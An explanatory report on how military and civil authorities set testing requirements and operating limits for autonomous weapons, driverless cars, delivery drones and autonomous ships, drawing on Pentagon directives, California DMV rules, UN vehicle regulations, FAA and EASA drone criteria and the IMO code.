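On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and robots. It would be the twelfth *combatant command*, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that under a memo of 30 November the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

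The memo assigns the command to help "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. Hegseth wants it to have powers like those of a military service. Combatant commands usually fight with weapons that the services have developed and tested, so this would put more of both the buying and the use of weapons under one commander. That commander would hear quickly from users when a drone failed, but would also be under pressure to show results within a year and would have less reason to listen to testers who wanted more time.

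The directive gives the commander of Special Operations Command, which develops some of its own equipment, the same duties as the heads of the services to test weapons and submit them for review. The Pentagon could add the new command to the directive in the same way. Creating the new command requires legislation, but according to Vincent's account of the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers to it if Congress doesn't act.

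### The Senate's draft rules

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but a law would bind it. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would make the senior review a legal requirement. According to Liang, the draft would require autonomous weapons to have human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, a fail-safe return to manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. These records could help testers explain misses like those of the Virtus drones. The draft would also ban the use of autonomy or AI in deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

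The draft also sets criteria for testing and makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. This is close to the wording of the existing directive, but the draft would give the job to an office that has lost most of its civilian posts. The duty would have little effect unless Congress restored the office's funding and staff.

A new repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable because they usually outnumber accidents and can reveal the same fault earlier. But the repository would also need to record how often people use each weapon, or nobody could calculate a failure rate from it.

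Several senators had introduced their own bills. The committee drew mainly on one by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and partly on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) covers Kelly's provision on human authority over lethal force. The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to maximise its use of the weapons and proposes a dedicated robotics command.

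The House committee had approved a shorter version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would let it decide the details. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would reach final passage. A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

### Legal reviews and conditions of use

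Most countries have published nothing like the American directive, and the main formal check they share is a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but the American directive also requires legal reviews.

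The words "some or all" allow a review to set a limit instead of only approving or rejecting a weapon. Suppose tests show that the imaginary munition mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for radar vehicles in open desert and 10% in towns. In a desert area with five civilian vehicles, it would wrongly pick out a civilian vehicle about once in 20 missions. In a town with 100 civilian vehicles, it would wrongly pick out about ten per mission. A lawyer could approve the munition for use in the desert but not in the town.

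The International Committee of the Red Cross recommends this approach in its 2006 guide to legal reviews. Reviewers can approve a weapon on condition that the armed force limits its use, and the force should then write the limit into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. As with Brimstone's radar-guided mode, a better sensor could justify a new review but could not lift the condition by itself.

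The lawyers depend on the testers' numbers. If a trial never included civilian vehicles, the lawyers can't know how often the munition would attack them, and the cautious answer is to allow it only where there are no civilian vehicles. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and no outside body checks them, so a state can approve its own weapon on weak test evidence without anyone finding out.

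### Britain's JSP 936

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued *JSP 936, Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI throughout British defence, from office software to weapons. This includes unarmed systems such as self-driving supply trucks, which the American directive leaves out. But JSP 936 probably wouldn't cover a weapon that chose targets by simple hand-written rules, while the American directive would.

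JSP 936 makes the level of approval depend on the level of risk, rather than sending certain weapons to a fixed panel. Project teams must assess ethical, safety and legal risks and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. Each defence organisation must also have a senior officer who is accountable for the responsible use of AI. Basing approval on risk is more flexible than the American list of exemptions, since a dangerous defensive weapon isn't exempt from scrutiny merely because of its category. But it also relies more on the team's own first assessment, and a team that underrates the risk may keep the decision at its own level.

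The limits usually appear in older kinds of document. For military aircraft, Britain uses a *release to service*, which authorises ordinary flying and states the conditions under which the aircraft is safe. A limit on where a drone may fly autonomously fits easily into such a document, alongside the limits on wind and weight.

### The Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

The Red Cross wants some limits to apply to every country. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed restricting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they may be used, for example only where there are no civilians. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

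Under these proposals, whether a weapon is predictable enough is largely a question for testers, so a maker could try to avoid the ban on unpredictable weapons by producing better evidence. The ban on targeting people rests on ethics and on the danger to civilians and surrendering soldiers, so even a perfect score in recognising soldiers would not lift it. The other restrictions closely resemble the engagement limits in the American directive, except that the directive lets each commander choose the time and area.

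States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Since 2023 a group of government experts has been assigned to draft elements of a possible agreement, and its report is due at the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Drafts from the group's chair included limits on targets, duration and area similar to the Red Cross's. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block a result that most others want.

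Most states want more limits on autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. Such resolutions aren't binding, and no treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons is in force, so an army's limits on them currently come from general law and its own rules.

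### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

China has published its diplomatic position but no counterpart to DOT&E's reports. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it described the weapons it would ban as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Very few weapons have all five features, and a weapon with a working off switch would not be banned. The definition therefore reveals little about the limits Chinese testers impose on the weapons China builds.

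Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. The best public evidence of its practice is the Uran-9, a small, mostly remote-controlled robot tank that it tried out in Syria. In June 2018 Defence Blog reported findings that a Russian military researcher had presented at a conference. The vehicle lost contact with its operators 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among buildings, they could control it from only 300 to 500 metres away, not the several kilometres its makers had promised. It also had trouble firing on the move.

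These findings imply severe limits. For example, the vehicle would have to stay within 500 metres of its operators, which would put the operators within range of enemy rifles. The researcher concluded that such robots would not be ready for ordinary combat for another 10 to 15 years. Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service within about a year. Its makers said they had fixed the faults, but no comparable account of a repeat trial is public.

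Israel has used weapons with a good deal of autonomy for decades. Its Harpy drone searches an area for radar signals and dives into the source, so its main limits are the type of target and the search area. Israel has told other governments that it reviews the legality of new weapons. It doesn't publish the reviews or the test results behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether a particular limit on the Harpy came from a trial, a lawyer or a commander.

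Ukraine tests some weapons in combat. In July 2025 Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology, launched a scheme that lets foreign companies send weapons for Ukrainian units to try at the front. The companies then receive reports on how the weapons performed. At the front, weapons face real jamming, mud and enemy fire, which a test range can only imitate. But the units using them seldom control the conditions or record every attempt, as the dispute over the HX-2's takeoffs showed.

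Ukrainian units also help choose what they receive. Since 2025, many have earned points for confirmed strikes and spent them on drones in an online market, so a model that fails too often can lose its buyers without a formal restriction. This works quickly for a cheap drone that misses, but badly for a rare fault that kills civilians or friendly troops, because the unit choosing the next drone may never have seen it.

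## How do civil regulators set limits from test results?

Civil regulators mostly set limits by attaching conditions to a permit or certificate. A company shows what its vehicle can do, and the regulator lets it operate on certain roads, at certain speeds or, if it flies, over a certain number of people. The main exception is the American federal system for cars, which lets a company sell a vehicle without first showing the government how well it drives itself. Civil regulators publish more than armed forces do, so outsiders can often trace a limit to the evidence behind it.

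### California's three stages

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It must test first with a safety driver in the car and then without one before it can apply to offer a service to the public. It also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers.

The DMV approved a new version of its rules on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules open the state to self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds, which California had previously banned. They also set a minimum distance for each stage of testing, as Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports:

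| Stage | Minimum distance before the next stage | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks | Drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | Another 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks | Drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel |
| Deployment | None | Offer a service to the public within the permit's limits |

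At least 200,000 of the million test miles required for a heavy truck must be driven in California, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

These distances are too short to show that a car is safe. American drivers injure about 77 people per 100 million miles, by the figures in the RAND study of driverless cars. A car that injured people ten times as often would still have a 68% chance of driving 50,000 miles without injuring anyone. The million miles for trucks are a better test, because a truck with that same injury rate would have only about a 1 in 2,200 chance of finishing them without injuring anyone. But a truck twice as dangerous as a human driver would have a 21% chance.

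So the company also has to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. It must cover the hardware, the software and how the company runs its fleet. The mileage minimum prevents a company from submitting a persuasive safety case for a vehicle that has hardly been driven on the road.

### What a California permit allows

The company proposes its own operational design domain, including the roads, speeds and weather in which the car will drive itself. Since 2018, California has required that the car be unable to drive itself outside that domain. Many limits never appear as a regulator's refusal because a company can leave conditions it hasn't tested, such as snow, out of its application.

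Two permits the DMV announced on the same day in September 2021 show how much the limits can differ. Cruise could run its cars in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, in weather no worse than light rain and light fog. Waymo could run its cars at any hour in San Francisco and neighbouring San Mateo County, on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. Waymo still had safety drivers in its cars, which explains part of the difference.

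The DMV can tighten a company's permit after issuing it. Under the 2026 rules, the department can limit the company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive, when public safety requires it. The freeway ban that California imposed on Waymo in November 2026 is one such restriction. The rules also authorise emergency geofencing, according to S&P Global's *California DMV adopts comprehensive autonomous vehicle rules for light- and heavy-duty fleets*, so officials can keep driverless cars away from a fire or a crime scene.

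Companies must also report how many miles they drive. This should help fill the gap that stopped the insurance institute's researchers from calculating crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

The DMV can still revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define the term. An undefined standard lets the DMV act on a danger nobody foresaw, but makes it hard for a company to know in advance how many failures are too many.

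### Cruise loses its permits

The DMV's first big test of these powers came in 2023. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. A smaller fleet reduces the number of accidents without making any one car safer.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and started its usual fallback of pulling over, which would have been sensible in most collisions.

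Cruise's cars had already driven about five million miles without a driver, 100 times the distance California now requires at that stage. A higher mileage requirement would probably not have revealed the fault, but a test of the fallback might have, for example by checking whether the car looked for a person underneath before moving again.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the impact but not of the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play regulators the full video, but that internet problems had sometimes interrupted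 it and nobody had pointed out the dragging.

The suspension had no end date, and the DMV said it would reinstate the permits only once Cruise had met the DMV's requirements. Cruise kept its permit to test with safety drivers, so it could still collect evidence. But it soon stopped driverless operations across the country, and it had not regained its California driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

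The accusation about the video probably did as much damage as the accident. A regulator that trusts the company's account of what went wrong can respond to a bad fallback with a narrow limit, but without that trust it can't tell how narrow the limit should be.

### The federal system: sell first, recall later

The US government regulates how vehicles are built and leaves most rules about driving to the states. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. They don't need federal approval to sell them, and the standards don't include a test of how well software drives.

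The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, mostly acts after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. If it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, although companies usually start one voluntarily while NHTSA investigates. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision.

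A federal recall required Cruise to repair a known fault in every affected car, while a California suspension kept the cars off the state's roads until Cruise could satisfy the DMV. Cruise completed the recall but did not get its permits back as a result.

NHTSA has more control when a vehicle doesn't meet the existing standards. In 2020 the delivery company Nuro wanted to build a small robot van without mirrors, since it would carry no people. NHTSA granted an exemption for up to 5,000 vans over two years, with a top speed of 25 miles per hour, and required Nuro to report on how they performed. NHTSA could not have set conditions this way on an ordinary car with a steering wheel and mirrors, even if its software drove worse than Nuro's, because that car would not have needed an exemption.

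The federal approach makes sense for equipment that engineers understand well, such as headlights, because a maker that breaks the standard can expect NHTSA to find out. It works less well for driving software, because NHTSA has to find evidence of a defect, and much of that evidence comes from crashes on public roads. States can demand evidence earlier, but they differ widely in what they require. Arizona, for instance, has mostly relied on companies' written statements that their cars meet the law.

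### Regulation 157 and the 60 km/h limit

Japan, most of Europe and many other countries use *type approval*, under which a manufacturer needs an official certificate before it can sell a new model. Many of the technical rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply one of these rules accept each other's approvals under it. The United States has not joined the agreement.

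In June 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 157, its first binding rules for cars that drive themselves while the person in the driver's seat looks away. The regulation covered automated lane keeping, in which the car stays in its lane and controls its own speed. It allowed this only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so in practice cars could use it only in motorway traffic jams.

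The regulation sets out which collisions the car must avoid. One test involves a slower vehicle that cuts in from the next lane. If *v* is the difference between the two speeds in metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact, in seconds, is more than:

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

The formula assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. At a speed difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is about 1.2 seconds before collision, or a gap of about 12 metres. At 20 m/s it is about 2 seconds, or 40 metres. If the other driver cuts in closer than that, a collision doesn't count as a failure under the regulation. The formula gives testers a clear pass mark, which they can't get from the term "unreasonable risk".

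A higher top speed makes several parts of the approval harder. The original regulation required the car to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so 46 metres is enough. From 130 km/h it needs about 148 metres. When the car asks for help, the driver also has up to 10 seconds to respond before the car starts to stop by itself. In that time a car at 60 km/h covers 167 metres, and one at 130 km/h covers 361.

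In June 2022 the forum raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, effective January 2023. This didn't raise the limit on any car already on the road, because each manufacturer has to show how fast its own car can safely go, up to that maximum. Mercedes-Benz had received German approval for its system at 60 km/h in December 2021, and it needed a further approval, in December 2024, to reach 95 km/h.

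### The new UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one kind of driving. On 24 June 2026, the forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules cover cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that they came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true.

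Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. The forum also adopted a parallel text, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) summarises. The parallel text requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in use.

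There are two texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. One, adopted under the 1958 agreement, suits countries that approve vehicles before sale. The parallel text falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, countries in the 1998 agreement may write the text into their own law. NHTSA could therefore adopt the same technical requirements and still let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

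The approval rules, draft Regulation 185, are not yet in force. The formal notice to governments gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The UN received the draft on 28 July, so the period runs until at least late January 2027.

This approach is more flexible than Regulation 157, since a manufacturer can seek approval for a city taxi or a motorway truck without waiting for the UN to write rules for each. But it gives approval authorities a harder job. A tester can check whether a car avoids a vehicle that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but an official reading a safety case has to judge whether the manufacturer has considered enough situations, and two competent officials in different countries might disagree. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they were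 a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

### Britain and China

Britain takes part in the UN system but has added its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself. A company has to take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and inspectors can investigate incidents without having to assign blame.

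The Act sets the safety standard at no less than that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than matching the average driver, because average crash figures include people who are drunk, tired or texting. It is also harder to measure, because researchers can count all crashes per million miles but nobody keeps a separate count for careful drivers. Officials will probably have to rely on particular scenarios, such as whether the vehicle slows down beside a parked school bus. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it would allow small trials of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

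China has moved in smaller steps. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved its first two cars whose drivers may look away from the road. A Changan sedan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox sedan may do so at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. Neither may change lanes by itself in this mode, and at first only named fleet companies could use the cars.

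Each approval therefore limits speed, place, task and user. This keeps the first cars where their makers can watch them closely. The announcement gave the speeds but not the test results behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether 80 km/h reflects better sensors or a different kind of road.

### Two ways to let drones fly over people

A drone regulator can limit how badly a falling drone would hurt someone, or it can require evidence that the drone rarely falls. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, does both.

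The FAA's rule for small drones, *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021), has four categories. A Category 1 drone weighs at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and has no exposed blades that could cut skin. A Category 2 drone must not injure a person on impact more severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy would, roughly the energy of an 11-pound weight dropped from one foot. Category 3 raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds but sets tighter limits on where the drone may fly. A Category 4 drone can be more dangerous on impact, but it needs an airworthiness certificate.

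Delivery drones are usually too heavy to meet the injury limits. Amazon's MK27-2 weighs up to 89 pounds and cruises at up to 60 knots, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the aircraft. At that weight and speed, it carries about 14,000 foot-pounds of energy. It also exceeds the small-drone rule's 55-pound limit. Amazon therefore applied for a type certificate, which would require it to show that the drone is reliable.

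### The FAA's durability and reliability tests

The FAA designed its *durability and reliability* process for drones it considers low-risk compared with ordinary aircraft. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), such a drone may have up to 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy, about as much as a 1.5-tonne car moving at 24 km/h. It must stay within 400 feet of the ground, and one pilot may supervise no more than 20 drones. It may fly over people, but not over open-air crowds.

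The manufacturer flies at least three identical drones for an agreed number of hours. The manufacturer fails the test if a drone crashes, goes out of control, leaves its permitted area or makes an emergency landing outside its recovery zone. The FAA told commenters that there was "no acceptable percentage of failures in testing". An industry group asked whether a company could find the cause of a failure, fix it and continue without restarting the count. The FAA replied that the purpose of the testing was to accumulate hours successfully and that it didn't intend analysis to be part of the process.

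The number of test hours a drone needs depends on who might be underneath it. The FAA first planned to set the hours by population density and to write the highest density tested onto the certificate. It dropped this plan because population density only measures where people live. A drone might cross a dense city above an empty park, or fly over an industrial district where nobody lives but thousands work. The FAA now considers the whole operating environment, so a drone that sprays fields needs fewer hours than the same drone delivering parcels in a city. It agrees with each applicant on how to show compliance, and its published criteria for Amazon's drone don't specify a number of hours.

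The tests also set limits on weather, weight, range and time of day. ASTM gives the minimum demonstration for each. For example, a company that wants to fly at night must make at least three night flights, and one that wants a pilot to supervise ten drones must fly all ten at once. If the drone has no protection against lightning, the flight manual must ban flights in weather that could produce it.

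Three night flights are too few to be strong evidence, and a company could fly most of its other hours on mild afternoons. A regulator concerned about night flights would need to require a minimum number of night hours.

Testers must also cause failures on purpose. They switch off a motor, cut the radio link during takeoff and landing, block satellite positioning and turn off the control station, and the drone must not go out of control or leave its area. When one pilot supervises several drones, at least three must have faults at the same time, including one that the pilot has to deal with. This is a better test of a 20-to-1 ratio of drones to pilots than hours of uneventful flying, in which a pilot may have nothing to do.

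The Air Line Pilots Association asked the FAA to add requirements for geofencing and for equipment to avoid other aircraft. The FAA left both optional because a company could control those risks in other ways, such as by flying where there is little traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested that the FAA also require a structured process for writing critical software. The FAA declined, saying that testing the whole drone would give enough confidence. That is reasonable for faults that show up often, but less so for faults that appear only in unusual conditions.

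The process has been much slower than the FAA expected. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), for which researchers followed several manufacturers through the process for 23 months, puts the original estimate at 90 days. After two and a half years, only a few companies had reached the flight tests. The FAA changed document templates along the way, reviews could take more than three months, and the switch from population density to "reliability category" disrupted companies' budgets and test plans. Some companies dropped out. The company that makes Wing's 15-pound delivery drone applied in September 2018, and the FAA published criteria for the drone more than five years later (FAA, 2024).

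### Europe's flight hours

European regulators publish their hour figures. They rate each planned drone operation with a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), which runs from I to VI and depends on the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) links each level to a maximum rate of losing control, and it uses the same statistical rule as the truck's 300 clean runs to turn that rate into hours. The British guidance, UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, gives the hours for four levels:

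| Level | Highest acceptable rate of losing control | Flight hours needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL I | Once in 10 hours | 30 |
| SAIL II | Once in 100 hours | 300 |
| SAIL III | Once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| SAIL IV | Once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |

Three drones each flying eight hours a day would take 125 days to reach a combined 3,000 hours and almost three and a half years to reach 30,000. The British regulator considers the method unworkable above SAIL V.

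A drone needs to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. One that barely meets it, losing control once in 1,000 hours on average, has only a 5% chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, a drone must lose control no more than about once in 28,000 hours.

The British guidance also ties the number of people a drone may fly over to its record of flight hours. An operator might start at SAIL II, flying over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. If it flies 3,000 hours without losing control of the drone, the regulator may let it fly over areas with up to 5,000. The permitted population density rises tenfold while the acceptable rate of losing control falls to a tenth, so the expected number of people hit per flight hour stays the same. For example, if a falling drone hits anyone within an area of 10 square metres, both limits allow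 it to hit about one person per 20,000 flight hours, assuming people are spread evenly and nothing else protects them.

These hours can come from ordinary paid flights, which makes the evidence cheaper and more realistic. The people under the early flights take some of the risk, but there are fewer of them. The operator has to fly the same drone in the same conditions throughout. It couldn't use hours flown over villages in calm weather to justify flying in strong winds, and the regulator would also want to know whether a city creates new hazards, such as gusts between tall buildings.

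EASA is more lenient than the FAA about failures during testing. The company has to find the cause and can then change the design, change the procedures or accept a limitation. It may have to repeat some tests to show that its earlier hours still count, and in extreme cases it has to start again. This gives companies a reason to investigate a failure instead of hoping it won't recur. But a company may settle on a convenient explanation, so the regulator has to agree with both the cause and the fix.

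Who checks the evidence depends on the level. According to Unmanned Airspace, in 2025 manufacturers could declare compliance themselves at SAIL III but needed a design verification report from EASA at SAIL IV. EASA's *Special Condition Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) explains that a full EASA certificate permits only the kind of operation the applicant described.

### What happened after Amazon's crashes

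Amazon has tested its delivery drones at Pendleton, Oregon, where several have crashed. In June 2021 an MK27 lost a motor as it changed from vertical to forward flight. It flipped over, fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned roughly 25 acres. The FAA's criteria require the applicant to show in a test that the drone stays under control after losing a motor. In December 2021 Amazon changed its application to a revised model, the MK27-2, although the FAA's notice doesn't connect the change to the crash.

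Amazon started delivering to customers by drone in 2022 under an exemption, without waiting for a type certificate. The FAA restricted flights over people and roads. Such an exemption lets the regulator allow a small service while the evidence is incomplete, but the drones have to avoid much of a normal town.

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's newer MK30 drones crashed at Pendleton within minutes of each other in light rain. Federal accident investigators found that the drones' *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had given false altitude readings. As a result, the software registered the drones as landed and switched off their motors while they were still more than 150 feet up. A recent software update had made the sensor more likely to give false readings in rain.

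The following month Amazon stopped all its drone deliveries, which were then in Texas and Arizona. It changed the software, got the FAA's approval and restarted about two months later. Amazon said the crashes were not the main reason for the pause and mentioned a risk that dust in Arizona could also cause false readings from the sensor.

If dust could cause the same error, a ban on flying in rain would have been too narrow, because a single false landing signal could switch off the motors in mid-air, whatever caused it. Bloomberg reported that Amazon's earlier drones had leg switches that helped confirm a landing and that the MK30 did not. A physical switch would at least have failed for different reasons than a laser in rain, but Amazon disputed that removing the switches had made the drone less safe.

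The crashes also show why both the American and European tests require a single, unchanged version of the drone, since hours flown with the older software would not have tested the update.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

American drone pilots normally have to keep their aircraft in view, so companies that want to make longer deliveries need individual permission. In November 2026, for example, the FAA authorised Skyways to fly its V2 drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to an offshore platform (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*). The authorisation covers only that operator and route.

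A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace most of this with standard requirements. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that qualified operators could then fly routinely without case-by-case waivers. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards instead of going through the slow certificate process, but the FAA would still have to accept the declaration.

The FAA proposed the rule in August 2025 but missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order set for the final version, as DroneXL (2026) reported. The White House has been reviewing the final text since 10 July. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule by 7 December 2026, and it was still under review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

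Much of the delay comes from a dispute over who gives way. Drones normally have to yield to aircraft with people on board. The proposal would reverse this in some places if the crewed aircraft doesn't broadcast its position electronically, but not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas. Ryan adds that GAO found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other.

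The right-of-way rule determines what a drone's maker has to prove. If the drone must always give way, the maker has to show that it can detect a small aeroplane that broadcasts nothing, which is a hard test for a light drone. If the aeroplane must give way, the drone only needs to receive broadcasts and be visible. But the aeroplane's pilot may have trouble seeing a small drone, so this rule could move the risk to the pilot without removing it.

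### A ship code without test hours

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). The code has applied since 1 July, but countries don't have to follow it. Countries previously dealt with such ships largely through experimental approvals and national arrangements, as gCaptain notes.

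The code sets goals for autonomous ships. They have to be as safe as people would expect conventional ships to be, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, and they still have to comply with the main treaty on safety at sea. The code has no testing requirement like the 3,000 flight hours for a European drone, and leaves it to the ship's *flag state*, the country that registers it, to decide how much testing is enough.

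A draft of the code defined an autonomous ship as one whose systems were "designed and proved" to work without human help, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of the draft. Under that wording, an owner would need trial results before it could call the ship autonomous. The IMO's separate 2019 guidelines on trials ask owners to assess the risks beforehand, keep the trial at least as safe as normal operation and warn others who might be affected.

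Requiring a fixed number of test hours would be hard to justify for autonomous ships at this stage because there are few of them, they differ greatly in size and route, and a large one may meet a dangerous crossing situation only occasionally. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) instead plans an "experience-building phase" to learn from the first ships. Its safety committee was due to start designing it in December 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

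Until then, two flag states could approve similar ships on very different evidence. The code does require every ship to have a master, who can be ashore but remains in charge at all times. A master on land can't feel the ship roll or hear an engine fail, so trials also need to test whether the sensors and displays give the master enough information to take charge.

### Who has to prove what

These systems differ most when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody has tested a new vehicle, drone or ship in snow:

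| System | What happens without snow tests | Who has to produce evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US federal car rules | The manufacturer can sell the car for use in snow. | NHTSA, if it wants to force a recall |
| California permits | Snow stays outside the permit unless the company applies to include it. | The company |
| UN type approval | The manufacturer leaves snow out of the approved conditions or tests the car in it. | The manufacturer |
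| FAA drone certificates | The flight manual bans flights in snow. | The manufacturer |
| European drone hours | Hours flown in other weather don't support flights in snow. | The manufacturer or operator |
| Ship code | The flag state decides. | The owner, to the flag state's satisfaction |

It generally makes sense to put the burden of proof on the company, because it has the machine, the engineers and the data. NHTSA has to reconstruct a defect from crash reports and whatever it can get from the manufacturer. A company that wants a permit has a reason to hand over at least its favorable results.

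The cost of proving that a machine is safe can also keep useful machines out of service. A large company can pay for 3,000 hours of flying and several years of paperwork more easily than a small one, and a delivery drone that is never approved can't prevent accidents that a van might cause. Staged permits reduce this problem because they let a company earn money and collect evidence while it works under tight limits.

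The burden of proof can shift after approval. California's DMV was able to suspend Cruise within weeks and leave the company to show why it should return. NHTSA has to establish a defect before it can force an unwilling company to carry out a federal recall, and the cars can stay on the road while it investigates. California's approach is safer when a fault might kill someone next week, but it lets a regulator close a business before anyone has fully tested the evidence against it.

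## When may a restriction be lifted, and what happens when the software changes?

An authority can lift a restriction once it has good evidence about the conditions the restriction ruled out. The supply truck's daylight limit, for example, rests on 400 runs of one version of its software, which failed six times at dusk. If engineers repair the software, those six failures may no longer count against the truck, but its 300 clean daylight runs also become weaker evidence in its favour, because the new version didn't make them.

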